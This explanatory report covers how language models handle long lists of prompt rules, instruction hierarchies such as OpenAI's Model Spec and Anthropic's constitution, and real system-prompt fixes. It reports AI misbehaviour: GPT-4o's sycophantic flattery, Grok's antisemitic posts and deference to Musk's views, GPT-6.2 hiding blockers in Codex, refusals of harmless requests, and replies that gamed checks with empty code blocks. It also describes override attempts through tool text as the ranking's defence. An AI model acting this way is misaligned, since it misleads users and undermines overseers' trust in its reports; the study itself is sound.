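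The same held across the six models in the comparison. With ten rules, multiplying the success rates for each rule given alone missed the true rate of responses that followed every rule by an average of 34 percentage points. Multiplying the success rates measured when the rules were given together missed it by 2 points. Failures are therefore close to independent, but each added rule makes the model slightly less likely to follow the others, and these small losses multiply.

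Running the arithmetic backwards on Claude Sonnet 5's results gives the per-rule success rate that independent failures would require.

| Rules | Perfect essays | Prediction from the result at 10 rules | Implied success rate per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77% | 96.5% |

If a model's chance of following each rule fell by three percentage points, its IFScale score would barely change. But with 40 rules for an essay, the same drop would take the model from usually following all of them to usually breaking at least one.

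Vasileva reached a similar conclusion with a broader set of rules. In her data, per-instruction accuracy with *k* rules follows

72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1)

so each added rule leaves 92.2 percent of the previous accuracy. She fitted this curve to prompts with one to eight rules, and it predicted the averages for 9 to 12 rules to within 0.2 points. She also measured whether pairs of rules tend to fail together, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always do. The average was 0.067. The highest values belonged to rules that depend on the same feature, since a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that counts sentences.

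When given eight rules, the models in this study obeyed 41 percent of the individual rules and wrote a perfect reply 5.7 percent of the time. Raising 41 percent to the eighth power gives less than 0.1 percent. The results differ probably because the 41 percent averages strong and weak models, and the strong ones write most of the perfect replies. The formula describes the average of 15 models and would be a poor guide to any one of them.

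Harada and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict the perfect-response rate from the number of rules alone. This method assumes that each added rule lowers the log-odds of a perfect response by the same amount. A model fitted on up to nine rules missed the rate at ten by 3 points, and one fitted on up to five missed it by 15. Even a curve that fits well becomes unreliable a few rules beyond its data, so none of these formulas can reliably predict what happens at 100 rules.

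### Tension between rules

Rules weaken each other partly because they can conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) distinguishes hard conflicts from soft ones. In a hard conflict, no reply can satisfy every rule, as when one rule requires a word and another bans it. Rules in a soft conflict are difficult but possible to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating one.

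The IBM researchers measured soft conflict in sets of 2 to 10 instructions. For each pair in a set, they had a model answer several times with only those two instructions and counted the replies that broke at least one. A set's conflict score is the sum of these counts over all ordered pairs, divided by the number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten, while the share of instructions that Llama 3.3 70B followed fell from 88 to 66 percent.

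The rise in the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula gives a higher score almost automatically when each instruction has more partners. An instruction has one partner in a set of two and nine in a set of ten. The score divided by the number of partners is between 0.22 and 0.24 at every set size, so the average pair was about equally difficult throughout. The score also counts a pair as conflicting when one of its instructions is hard on its own.

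Comparing sets of the same size is more informative. Among sets of ten instructions, those with higher tension scores had lower compliance, measured after the model had revised its reply in a repair step. The correlation was −0.37, so the score accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in compliance. For sets of two the correlation was −0.79, but the score and the outcome come from nearly the same test at that size. Tension between pairs is therefore a cause of failure, but probably not the main one at ten instructions.

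Some of the tensions are easy to understand. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models up to 20 realistic rules for texts such as marketing emails. In nearly all of the models, texts that included the required keywords were more likely to miss the target for easy reading, since product keywords tend to be long words. Harada and colleagues found a more extreme case in programming, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit 97 percent of the time when it was the only rule but 2 percent of the time when there were five others. Two of those five required prose in the code (a description of each function and a licence notice), which may have caused the long lines.

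Vasileva, by contrast, found almost no pairs of rules in which obeying one went with breaking the other. But her program had already discarded incompatible combinations, including about 98 percent of the candidate sets of 12 rules, and ordinary system prompts aren't filtered this way.

She also wrote 444 prompts with contradictory rules, and every model family resolved the contradictions in the same way. When a required word contained a banned letter, the models included the word 73 percent of the time and never avoided the letter. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers with a certain sum, they obeyed the ban 91 percent of the time and never produced the required sum. If a prompt contains such a contradiction, the model follows these tendencies, unless the two rules come from different sources and the model has learned which source ranks higher.

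### Position in the list, format and placement

With about a dozen rules or fewer, order hardly matters. Vasileva shuffled the rules and found almost no relation between a rule's position and whether it was followed, and Elder and colleagues found no consistent pattern with ten rules. In IFScale's longer lists of words to include, models missed more of the later words. GPT-4.1 mini made 3.4 times as many errors in the last third of a 100-word list as in the first third. The bias against later words was strongest at around 150 to 200 words and shrank past 300, as models missed words throughout the list.

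Purpura and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models obeyed early rules more often, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models obeyed late ones more often. Part of the apparent advantage of early rules may come from the study's design, because a 20th rule appears only in lists of 20, and nearly all models complied less when lists had more than 15 rules. This cannot explain why the other models obeyed late rules more often.

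Format made little difference for most models. Eliav wrote the same rules in Markdown (text with symbols for headings and bullet points), plain text, prose and a table. For four of the five models, neither Markdown nor plain text was consistently better. The fifth, Qwen 35B, did better with plain text at five of the six list lengths, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the one large exception. With 40 rules, its per-instruction accuracy was 18 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text.

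Eliav also moved the whole list from the system prompt to the user's message. The table shows how this changed per-instruction accuracy at 160 rules.

| Model | Change when the rules are in the user's message |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points |

The smaller effects may be chance. Eliav's error margins are so narrow that they must treat the 160 checks on one essay as separate trials, although an essay that goes wrong tends to break many rules. Kutomanov cites work showing that ignoring such grouping can shrink error margins to as little as a third of their correct size. The effects for Gemini and Haiku are large enough to take more seriously, but they are opposite, so developers need to test placement on their own model.

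### How replies fail

In IFScale, omission was by far the most common failure when the number of required words was high. With 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout left out 35 for every one it included in a changed form, such as "strategic" for "strategy". For o3, the ratio was about 6 to 1.

Refusals became more common in the newer tests, for at least two reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 often returned an error instead of a report, apparently because its safety filter reacts to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", which are more likely to occur in a longer list. Arize had to remove suspicious words from the vocabulary before it could measure anything. GPT 5.5 sometimes began a very long report, then stopped with a message that it could not fit thousands of exact terms into a coherent text. Vasileva saw refusals even with short lists. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed tasks that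 were possible to complete, about half of the failures were refusals, compared with less than 1 percent for Llama models and Grok 4.1.

Other failures come from the chain of thought. With more than 5,000 words to include, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. The drop that Eliav saw in Gemini 3.5 Flash had a related cause, as many replies contained a fragment of what looked like the model's internal rule check and no essay. In Vasileva's study, raising the output limit for Claude 4.7 Opus from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second. Some low scores in these tests therefore come from a shortage of output space, which a developer can fix, and are weak evidence of how many rules the model can handle.

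A model can also pass the automated check without doing what the rule's writer wanted. One of Vasileva's rules required code blocks, and 82 percent of the replies that passed contained empty ones.

Models can usually still do the main task when given a long list of rules. The share of programs that worked stayed about the same as Harada and colleagues added style rules, and most models in IFScale kept their reports coherent. But Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment in which a rule about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93 to 27 percent.

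### Rules in real system prompts

Nearly all of these tests apply every rule to every reply. Many rules in a product's system prompt are conditional, such as Anthropic's rule about children's medicine, and most of these are irrelevant to any given request. Vasileva estimates that real systems typically place two to six main requirements on a reply, along with unstated norms. A prompt with hundreds of rules can therefore work well most of the time, although the model still has to recognise which rules apply.

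Models still fail many tests that use realistic instructions. Kutomanov describes AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark that uses system prompts and requests from real agent applications, with an average of about 12 requirements each. The best model obeyed all of them in fewer than 30 percent of cases. In AdvancedIF, another 2025 benchmark, experts wrote conversations with up to 20 criteria each, and GPT-5 met every criterion in 78 percent of the conversations.

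The higher figure may be inflated, because a language model did the grading in AdvancedIF. Harada and colleagues used both a program and a language model to grade the same replies to prompts with ten rules. According to the program, 21 percent of the replies followed all ten rules, but the language model passed 66 percent.

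## Which instruction wins when several conflict

The rules in those tests mostly came from a single author. In a product, several authors write the layers of standing instructions, which can contradict each other. An instruction hierarchy ranks these authors to determine whose instruction the model should follow in a conflict.

### Why rank has to be learned

Attention works the same way on every token, so nothing in the standard design makes a model treat a sentence in the system prompt as an instruction to follow and a sentence on a web page as only information. Models learn to rank text by the chat template's markers only through training. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

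Researchers at OpenAI proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, and that user messages should outrank the output of tools such as web search. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. In the first, the instructions were compatible. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction contradicted a higher-ranked one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. When no such answer was possible, they trained it to refuse.

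From enough examples like these, a model learns that the text after the system marker usually takes priority when instructions conflict. This tendency can fail, as can instruction following in general. The training made the model more resistant to several kinds of attack, including some not in the training data, but the model also refused some harmless requests.

### Requests that fit, conflict or raise something new

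If a system prompt makes the model a car salesman bot and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should comply because the request fits its role. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, the request conflicts with that role, so the bot should ignore the instruction if it can proceed without it and refuse otherwise.

A user may also ask for something the system prompt doesn't mention. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the car bot to explain the Navier-Stokes equation, which describes the flow of fluids. They class this as a conflict, although no rule forbids it. There is a similar case in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. A recipe app's bot declines to give the sports news because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions.

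When higher-ranked instructions don't mention a topic, whether the model should discuss it depends on what their author probably wanted. A system prompt for a general assistant may not mention sports, but users can still ask about them. A narrow role, such as answering questions about cars, can rule out thousands of requests without naming any, and its boundary is often unclear. A user who asks the car assistant how compound interest works is literally off topic, but may be about to buy a car on credit.

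### OpenAI's ranking

The 2025 Model Spec has five ranks and a class of text with no authority.

| Rank | Who can set it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec | No reproducing whole copyrighted books |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The company that builds the app | "Provide recipes and culinary advice" |
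| User | The person in the conversation | "Reply in Spanish" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Anyone | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages |

OpenAI reserves the term "system message" for its own text and calls an app builder's text a "developer message", though both are system prompts in the ordinary sense.

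The model should first collect every instruction that might apply to the request. It should then discard any that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-ranked instruction, any that a later message of the same rank replaces, and any that look like mistakes. It should follow the rest. Rank therefore matters only when instructions conflict, and if only the user has mentioned a subject, the model should follow the user's instruction in full.

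Some defaults are easier to override than others. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), context alone can override a guideline about tone. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implies permission to swear. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so that the user can see any change in the model's factual stance.

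In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models have to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the chain of command, which ranks instructions, "fundamentally unchanged", although OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help in difficult cases.

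OpenAI ranks instructions even though a capable model could weigh each one on its merits. It argues that it would otherwise have to train the model on its own view of what is good for society, which would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. The drawback of ranking is that a model should sometimes follow an instruction whose result many people would dislike.

### Anthropic's account

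The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 also ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the companies that build on Claude), then users, but the order is not strict. It compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer, whose instructions Claude should follow without a stated reason as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have one. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot direct it to work against them, and some protections hold whatever the operator writes. For example, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even when it may not explain why.

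Mowshowitz sees a broader difference in approach, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. The two accounts give the same answer for most everyday conflicts. For example, a shop's rule against recommending competitors would override a customer's request for such a recommendation under both.

### A conflict worked through the ranks

A hypothetical reading tutor for school pupils runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI forbids the model to reproduce copyrighted books at length. The app's builder has told the model to help pupils understand novels and never to write their essays. One pupil has saved preferences for replies in Spanish and no bullet points. The pupil now asks for the full first chapter of a recent novel, a finished essay about the novel, and a bulleted list of its main events.

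| Point at issue | Who wants what | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the chapter | OpenAI forbids it, the pupil asks for it | No chapter | Root outranks user |
| Essay | The builder forbids it, the pupil asks for it | No essay | Developer outranks user |
| Bullet points | The saved preference forbids them, the new request requires them | Bullet points | Same rank, and the later message wins |
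| Language | Only the saved preference mentions it | Spanish | No conflict |

The right reply is a bulleted list of events in Spanish, with an offer to summarise the chapter and perhaps a question to get the essay started. The developer could not have authorised the assistant to reproduce the chapter in full either. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer tells a library assistant that it can output any book in full, and the assistant should still decline.

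Whether the model should use bullet points depends on where the app puts saved preferences, because an instruction has the rank of the message that contains it. If the app copied the pupil's preferences into its own developer message, the old ban on bullet points would formally outrank the pupil's new request for them. A sensible model would probably infer, without being told, that the builder meant to let pupils change their minds.

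### Early tests of ordinary conflicts

Wallace and colleagues mostly tested attacks. Two benchmarks from 2025 test ordinary conflicts between instructions. *IHEval*, by Zhang and colleagues, has 3,538 examples across nine tasks, with agreeing or conflicting instructions in system messages, user messages, the conversation history and tool outputs. All 13 models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48 percent of the conflicts correctly.

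In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues gave six models a system message and a user message with conflicting instructions about the form of the answer, such as upper case in one and lower case in the other. The models often failed to put the system message first, and they favoured certain kinds of instruction regardless of which message contained them. Social cues such as "CEO requires", placed inside a single user message, influenced the models more than putting the instruction in the system message did, according to the summary in *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026).

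The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones have had more training on ranked instructions.

### Current models

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) reports the most favourable results for the ranking, from tests of 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of its conflicts with the user, and the user's request in 69.6 percent of its conflicts with text from a tool. Overall scores for following the ranking ranged from 32.9 percent for the worst configuration to 97.8 percent for the best. Among system-prompt rules, models were worst at following restrictions on which tools they could call.

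Some of these conflicts are easier to recognise than those in ordinary use. In many, the user openly asks the model to break the rule, and some of the system prompts warn the model to ignore attempts to override them. Others are closer to the accidental conflicts of everyday use, such as one in which the system prompt bans the word "example" and the user asks for a couple of examples.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models, using only conflicts over format, wording and style. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user's, and for the rest it made no difference which message an instruction was in. In the Gemma 4 family, the system message's advantage grew with model size.

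The researchers also examined the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an older small model that usually followed the user's instruction over the system message. They could tell from the activations which instruction the model would follow. By shifting those activations, they raised compliance with the system message from 13 to 53 percent, though only for four conflicts. The model was evidently able to follow many of the system instructions that it normally didn't.

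### Position, role and label

When a model doesn't follow a system prompt, the cause is hard to identify, because a system prompt comes before the user's message, has the system marker, and usually reads like a policy. To separate these differences, Laddha and colleagues wrote 1,080 tasks with up to five incompatible instructions each, kept the wording fixed, and changed only how each instruction reached the model. In one task, an operator policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note each specified a different way of capitalising the names in a data file. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, although tool results have no authority in OpenAI's ranking.

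The tests covered 14 open models with up to 122 billion parameters, most of them both with and without a chain of thought. The table shows results for four of the models without a chain of thought. The first column of results is for conflicts among instructions from the user, a tool result and a memory note. The second is for conflicts between an operator's instruction at the start and a later instruction from one of those three sources.

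| Model | Later instruction wins | Operator's instruction wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 79% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62% | 42% |

The Qwen models mostly followed the latest message, even when that meant ignoring the operator. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. When these models acted at all, they followed the operator in most conflicts. This fits the idea that models learn in training which messages take priority, although the two families differ in many other ways.

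The system marker could even weaken an instruction. The researchers placed the same policy at the start of the conversation, either in the system message or in a user message that labeled it as operator policy. In tasks about which tool to call or where to write a file, the policy won less often in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) than in the user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points across all models and modes. This may be because models see most requests for action in user messages during training.

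When two contradictory lines shared one message, the first won 72 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 23 to 63 percent when each line had its own message.

Some models do better when the prompt states the ranking. In another experiment, each instruction had a priority number, and the model had to follow the one with the lowest number. Qwen3.5-9B did so 73 percent of the time without a chain of thought and 91 percent with one. But no model reached 95 percent, even with only two levels of priority.

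These results are less discouraging for commercial products than they look, because the study includes no closed models and many of its conflicts are between arbitrary options. A model has a clearer basis for choosing when a shop's system prompt explicitly forbids what a customer asks for. Together, the 2026 studies suggest that the best models usually follow the higher-ranked instruction when the conflict is plain, while weaker models rely heavily on the order and wording of the instructions.

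Laddha and colleagues also cite a study of how labels affect answers to trivia questions. In seven of eight models, a note supporting a wrong answer changed 45 to 88 percent of correct answers when it was labelled a "verified source". This conflict was over facts rather than instructions, but it shows how much a short label can add to a text's influence on a model.

OpenAI reports that compliance with its whole Model Spec was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These totals cover matters such as tone and honesty as well as respect for the chain of command, where OpenAI also observed improvements. The company attributes the remaining gap partly to training that lags behind the document and partly to rare situations that training cannot cover.

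### Which lines of a custom prompt take effect

A user's custom instructions rank near the bottom, but many of them, such as those about language, length, layout and tone, usually compete only with defaults. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026. Instructions that change a stronger default have to be explicit. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses the user would like it. For example, "argue the socialist case" should work, but "I am a socialist" should not make the answers one-sided.

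Lines in a custom prompt that contradict the company's or the app builder's rules should have no effect, however forceful their wording. Declaring that the custom prompt overrides all other instructions does not raise its rank, because OpenAI's models should not let lower-ranked text change how they interpret higher-ranked rules. The user's later requests also override saved lines. For example, a request for a detailed explanation overrides the saved line "Keep answers under 100 words."

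A long custom prompt can also contradict itself, and rank cannot settle the conflict when both lines have the same author. OpenAI's rule that the later instruction wins applies to separate messages. Within one message, the models that Laddha and colleagues tested strongly favoured the earlier line. Deleting an old line is therefore safer than adding a correction at the end of a long prompt, since the model may keep following the old line.

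### Why the user often cannot see the reason

Most model providers keep their system prompts confidential. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) point out in *Prompt Governance?* that a reply can reflect instructions from several parties who cannot fully see each other's constraints. For example, OpenAI can add system messages that app builders don't know about.

A model's reply seldom shows that its instructions conflicted. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should typically ignore an instruction that a higher-ranked one overrides, and they need not mention it. In one example, a customer asks a shop's bot to buy a competitor's product. The recommended reply is "No" with an offer to describe the shop's own similar products, which doesn't tell the customer that a rule exists. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.9 percent of the replies that settled a conflict between two instructions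 flagged the conflict or hedged, according to a keyword search.

When a line in a custom prompt fails, the user can't easily tell whether a higher-ranked rule overrode it, its influence faded over a long conversation, or it got lost among too many other lines. Typing the same line into the chat is a rough test. If the model then complies, a higher-ranked rule probably wasn't the cause.

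## What prompt changes have done in real products

A company that writes a system prompt can change one line and compare the replies, and several companies have reported on such changes. But companies often change the model or the surrounding software in the same weeks, so the prompt change may not be what altered the model's behaviour. The evidence is stronger when someone runs the same model on the same tests with and without the line, which engineers call an ablation.

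### Style rules in successive Claude prompts

Willison's archive of the published Claude prompts lets anyone compare two versions word by word. An OpenAI model summarises each change for him. He doesn't trust Claude to do this because text from its own system prompt might influence its opinions.

The ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" first appeared in the Fable line with version 5.1. Breunig calls it a hot fix, a quick patch for a habit that was hard to train out or was reported too late. He also compared the prompts of four Opus models, from 4.6 to 5, and found that rules about emojis, bullet points, emotes between asterisks and words such as "honestly" and "actually" came and went between versions. He thinks Anthropic trains many of these habits out and then no longer needs the rules, but some habits return in a later model and Anthropic has to write the rules again.

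This explanation is plausible, but a prompt's history records only what Anthropic wrote. To confirm it, someone would have to count how often each model used "honestly" with and without the rule. Anthropic may also have dropped some rules because its taste changed.

For Fable 5, Anthropic banned bullets and numbered lists from reports and explanations unless the user asked for a list. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 still wrote in lists, with the bullets removed and the "short, curt points compressed into dense paragraphs". He partly blames the rule, which discouraged bullets without giving a reason. If the rule was meant to produce connected prose, the models followed its wording without achieving its purpose.

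The missing reason may not be the whole explanation, because the old rule also included a form for lists inside sentences, "some things include: x, y, and z", so the model was partly doing what Anthropic had asked. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed bullets where they help with clarity and ruled out formatting in friendly or emotional chats, because formatting makes a conversation feel more formal. That reason could help the model with cases the rule doesn't mention, such as a user who brings up a bereavement while working on a spreadsheet. But Breunig's complaint is one reader's judgement of style, and Fable 5.1 is a different model with a different prompt, so comparing it with the earlier model can't isolate the effect of the new wording.

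Anthropic makes some edits in response to outside events. Within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it over song lyrics, the company added a long section against reproducing lyrics, poems and well-known characters. The section includes a sample answer to a parent who wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude should recognise Sonic, decline to draw him and offer something original, such as a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent Claude the same request and got nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. This shows that a model can copy an example's incidental details along with the rule, but because he used the example's exact wording, it doesn't show whether the model would handle other characters equally well. Willison also wonders whether Fable 5.1 now mentions axolotls slightly more often in general.

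Anthropic also deletes rules. In the Fable 5 prompt, it told Claude not to thank people merely for reaching out and not to ask them to keep talking, so that Claude wouldn't encourage them to rely on it. Anthropic removed these lines from the Fable 5.1 prompt. Breunig speculates that it may have done so because the rules made conversations end abruptly or because they reduced use of the product, and says he would love to see the data.

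### The self-harm and child safety repairs

Anthropic published measurements for a prompt change that targeted more serious problems. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that the new model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessor and had room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic changed the prompt of its chat app, claude.ai, before release and says this largely dealt with the problems.

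The main test uses long conversations. Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it responds appropriately throughout. The table shows pass rates with no system prompt and with the claude.ai prompt.

| Model | Self-harm, no prompt | Self-harm, with prompt | Child safety, no prompt | Child safety, with prompt |
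|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) | 89% (±3) | 96% (±2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) | 92% (±3) | 85% (±4) |

Of the three models, Fable 5 has the lowest self-harm score without a prompt and the highest with one. The difference is far larger than the margins of error. Sonnet 4.6 has a lower child safety score with the prompt than without it, so safety instructions don't help every model on every test.

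These figures are better evidence than a comparison of two releases, because the model is the same in both conditions. But they compare the whole claude.ai prompt with no prompt, so the effect of the new lines could be smaller than the full difference. Anthropic also wrote those lines to address faults that its reviewers had found in its own tests, so the model may do less well with real users, whose conversations go wrong in ways the reviewers did not see.

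The reviewers also looked at individual behaviours, which the prompt improved to different degrees. After the update, Claude less often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a practice clinicians dispute, and less often gave users a diagnosis they had not mentioned. It still sometimes endorsed a user's decision to avoid professional help, though less than before. The prompt had the least effect on how often Claude agreed with users that self-harm works as a way of coping, and Anthropic is considering addressing this in training. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, the company added a line telling Claude not to say that self-harm helps users, "even when they say so themselves". Breunig hopes that the line will override the model's trained tendency to please users. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt again improved results for the 5.1 generation.

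The repair has a small drawback. Across all the sensitive topics in Anthropic's tests, the claude.ai prompt cut Fable 5's rate of harmful replies to single requests from about 3.1 to 1.5 percent, but raised its rate of refusing harmless requests from about 0.01 to 0.5 percent. Most users would not notice, but someone with an ordinary question about medication or depression is more likely than others to be refused.

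A fix made in a prompt works only where that prompt is used. In the claude.ai prompt, Anthropic directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, because the one the model learned about in training has closed. A developer who calls the same model without that prompt may still get the old helpline. Anthropic therefore encourages developers to write similar safeguards into their own prompts.

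### OpenAI's additions for Codex and study mode

OpenAI made a similar repair to its coding agent, Codex, in November 2026. In two of its alignment tests, the new GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this problem blocker deception. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. As with the Claude repair, the company that wrote the instructions also ran the tests.

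System prompts can also create a product feature. In July 2025 OpenAI launched study mode, in which ChatGPT acts as a tutor. OpenAI built it from custom system instructions written with teachers and other education specialists. Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to repeat them. They tell ChatGPT to ask about the student's goals and level, guide with questions and small steps, and check that the student can restate the idea. A line in capitals tells it not to do the student's work. Willison was struck by how much companies can get from careful prompt writing alone. The same model had previously tended to answer homework questions outright. The change in manner is easy to see, but it doesn't show whether students learn more.

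### The prompt fix for GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt as an emergency measure, after an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, caused the model to flatter users and praise bad ideas. OpenAI made the edit late on a Sunday and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The old prompt had told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

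OpenAI wrote afterwards that the edit was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, since restoring the old model took about a day. Its early assessment was that the flattery came from several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new prompt line therefore had to counteract a tendency that was still in the weights. Because OpenAI soon restored the old model instead of relying on the prompt, the episode gives little evidence of how well the line would have worked alone.

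### Grok in May and July 2025

The system prompt was the suspected cause of two episodes involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and promised to publish its prompts from then on. Outsiders could not verify this explanation, but it is consistent with how Grok behaved. A system prompt is present for every reply, so an instruction on one subject can affect conversations about another.

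In July, after another prompt update, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison first suspected an instruction in the published prompt not to avoid claims that are "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". Two days later, xAI blamed a different set of instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Those instructions had never appeared in the prompts that xAI published, so Willison could not have found them there.

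xAI said that it had run ablations to find the responsible lines. It also blamed instructions to reflect the tone of a post and to keep replies engaging, which had led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread. This is a stronger method than a guess from the wording, although xAI had an obvious interest in an explanation that left the model itself out of it.

The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a prompt change could not fully explain the behaviour, since a small edit would not make other companies' models produce racist output. He argued that even if the edit did unlock the behaviour, this pointed to a looser approach to safety at xAI. Both explanations can be true, because prompt text selects among the behaviours that training has made available. A line that is harmless with one model can therefore be disastrous with another.

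The July episode caused a second problem after xAI had removed the instructions. The newly released Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and repeated the name. When users asked for its opinion on a topic, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own but should align itself with the company.

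xAI repaired both faults with more prompt text. One new line told Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis", and another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later had to extend the line about Grok's identity with the words "even when asked". Prompt edits can take effect within hours, which makes them attractive in an emergency, but the speed also leaves little time to test what else they change.

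### A length limit that hurt Claude Code

In early 2026, Anthropic tested a prompt instruction for weeks but missed its side effect. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company added the instruction while preparing its coding agent for Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic's tests showed no loss of quality, and it released the instruction with the new model on April 16.

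By then, users had been complaining for weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the length limit on April 20.

The measured loss is modest and appeared in one test out of many, but Anthropic describes the line's effect on intelligence as "outsized" and writes that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. The result is notable because a rule about length affected how well the model programmed. One likely reason is that what a model writes later depends on what it has already written. The notes an agent writes between tool calls can hold a plan or an observation that it needs later, even if they look like chatter to the user. Anthropic mentions that Opus 4.7's long-windedness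 makes it smarter on hard problems, which fits this explanation.

The length limit can't have caused most of the complaints, because Anthropic began investigating them in early March, about six weeks before the limit existed. It found two other causes, neither of which was a prompt change.

| Change to Claude Code | Live | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
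| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | 3 percent drop in one test |

Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general decline. Someone who knew only about the length limit would have blamed it for far more of the March and April complaints than it caused. Ablation let Anthropic separate the limit's effect from those of the other changes.

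Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. It has also promised longer trials and a gradual release for changes that could make the model less capable. It keeps instructions meant for one model from reaching others, which is sensible because a line written for Opus 4.7 also lowered Opus 4.6's score.

OpenAI appears to set length more loosely. Text that a user extracted from GPT-5 in August 2025 sets the desired level of detail at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. It describes this as "only" a default, which a developer or user can override by asking for a different length. Willison could not confirm the text but suspects it is accurate. Anthropic's line had an exception for final responses but not for text between tool calls.

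### Experts who followed a hidden lean

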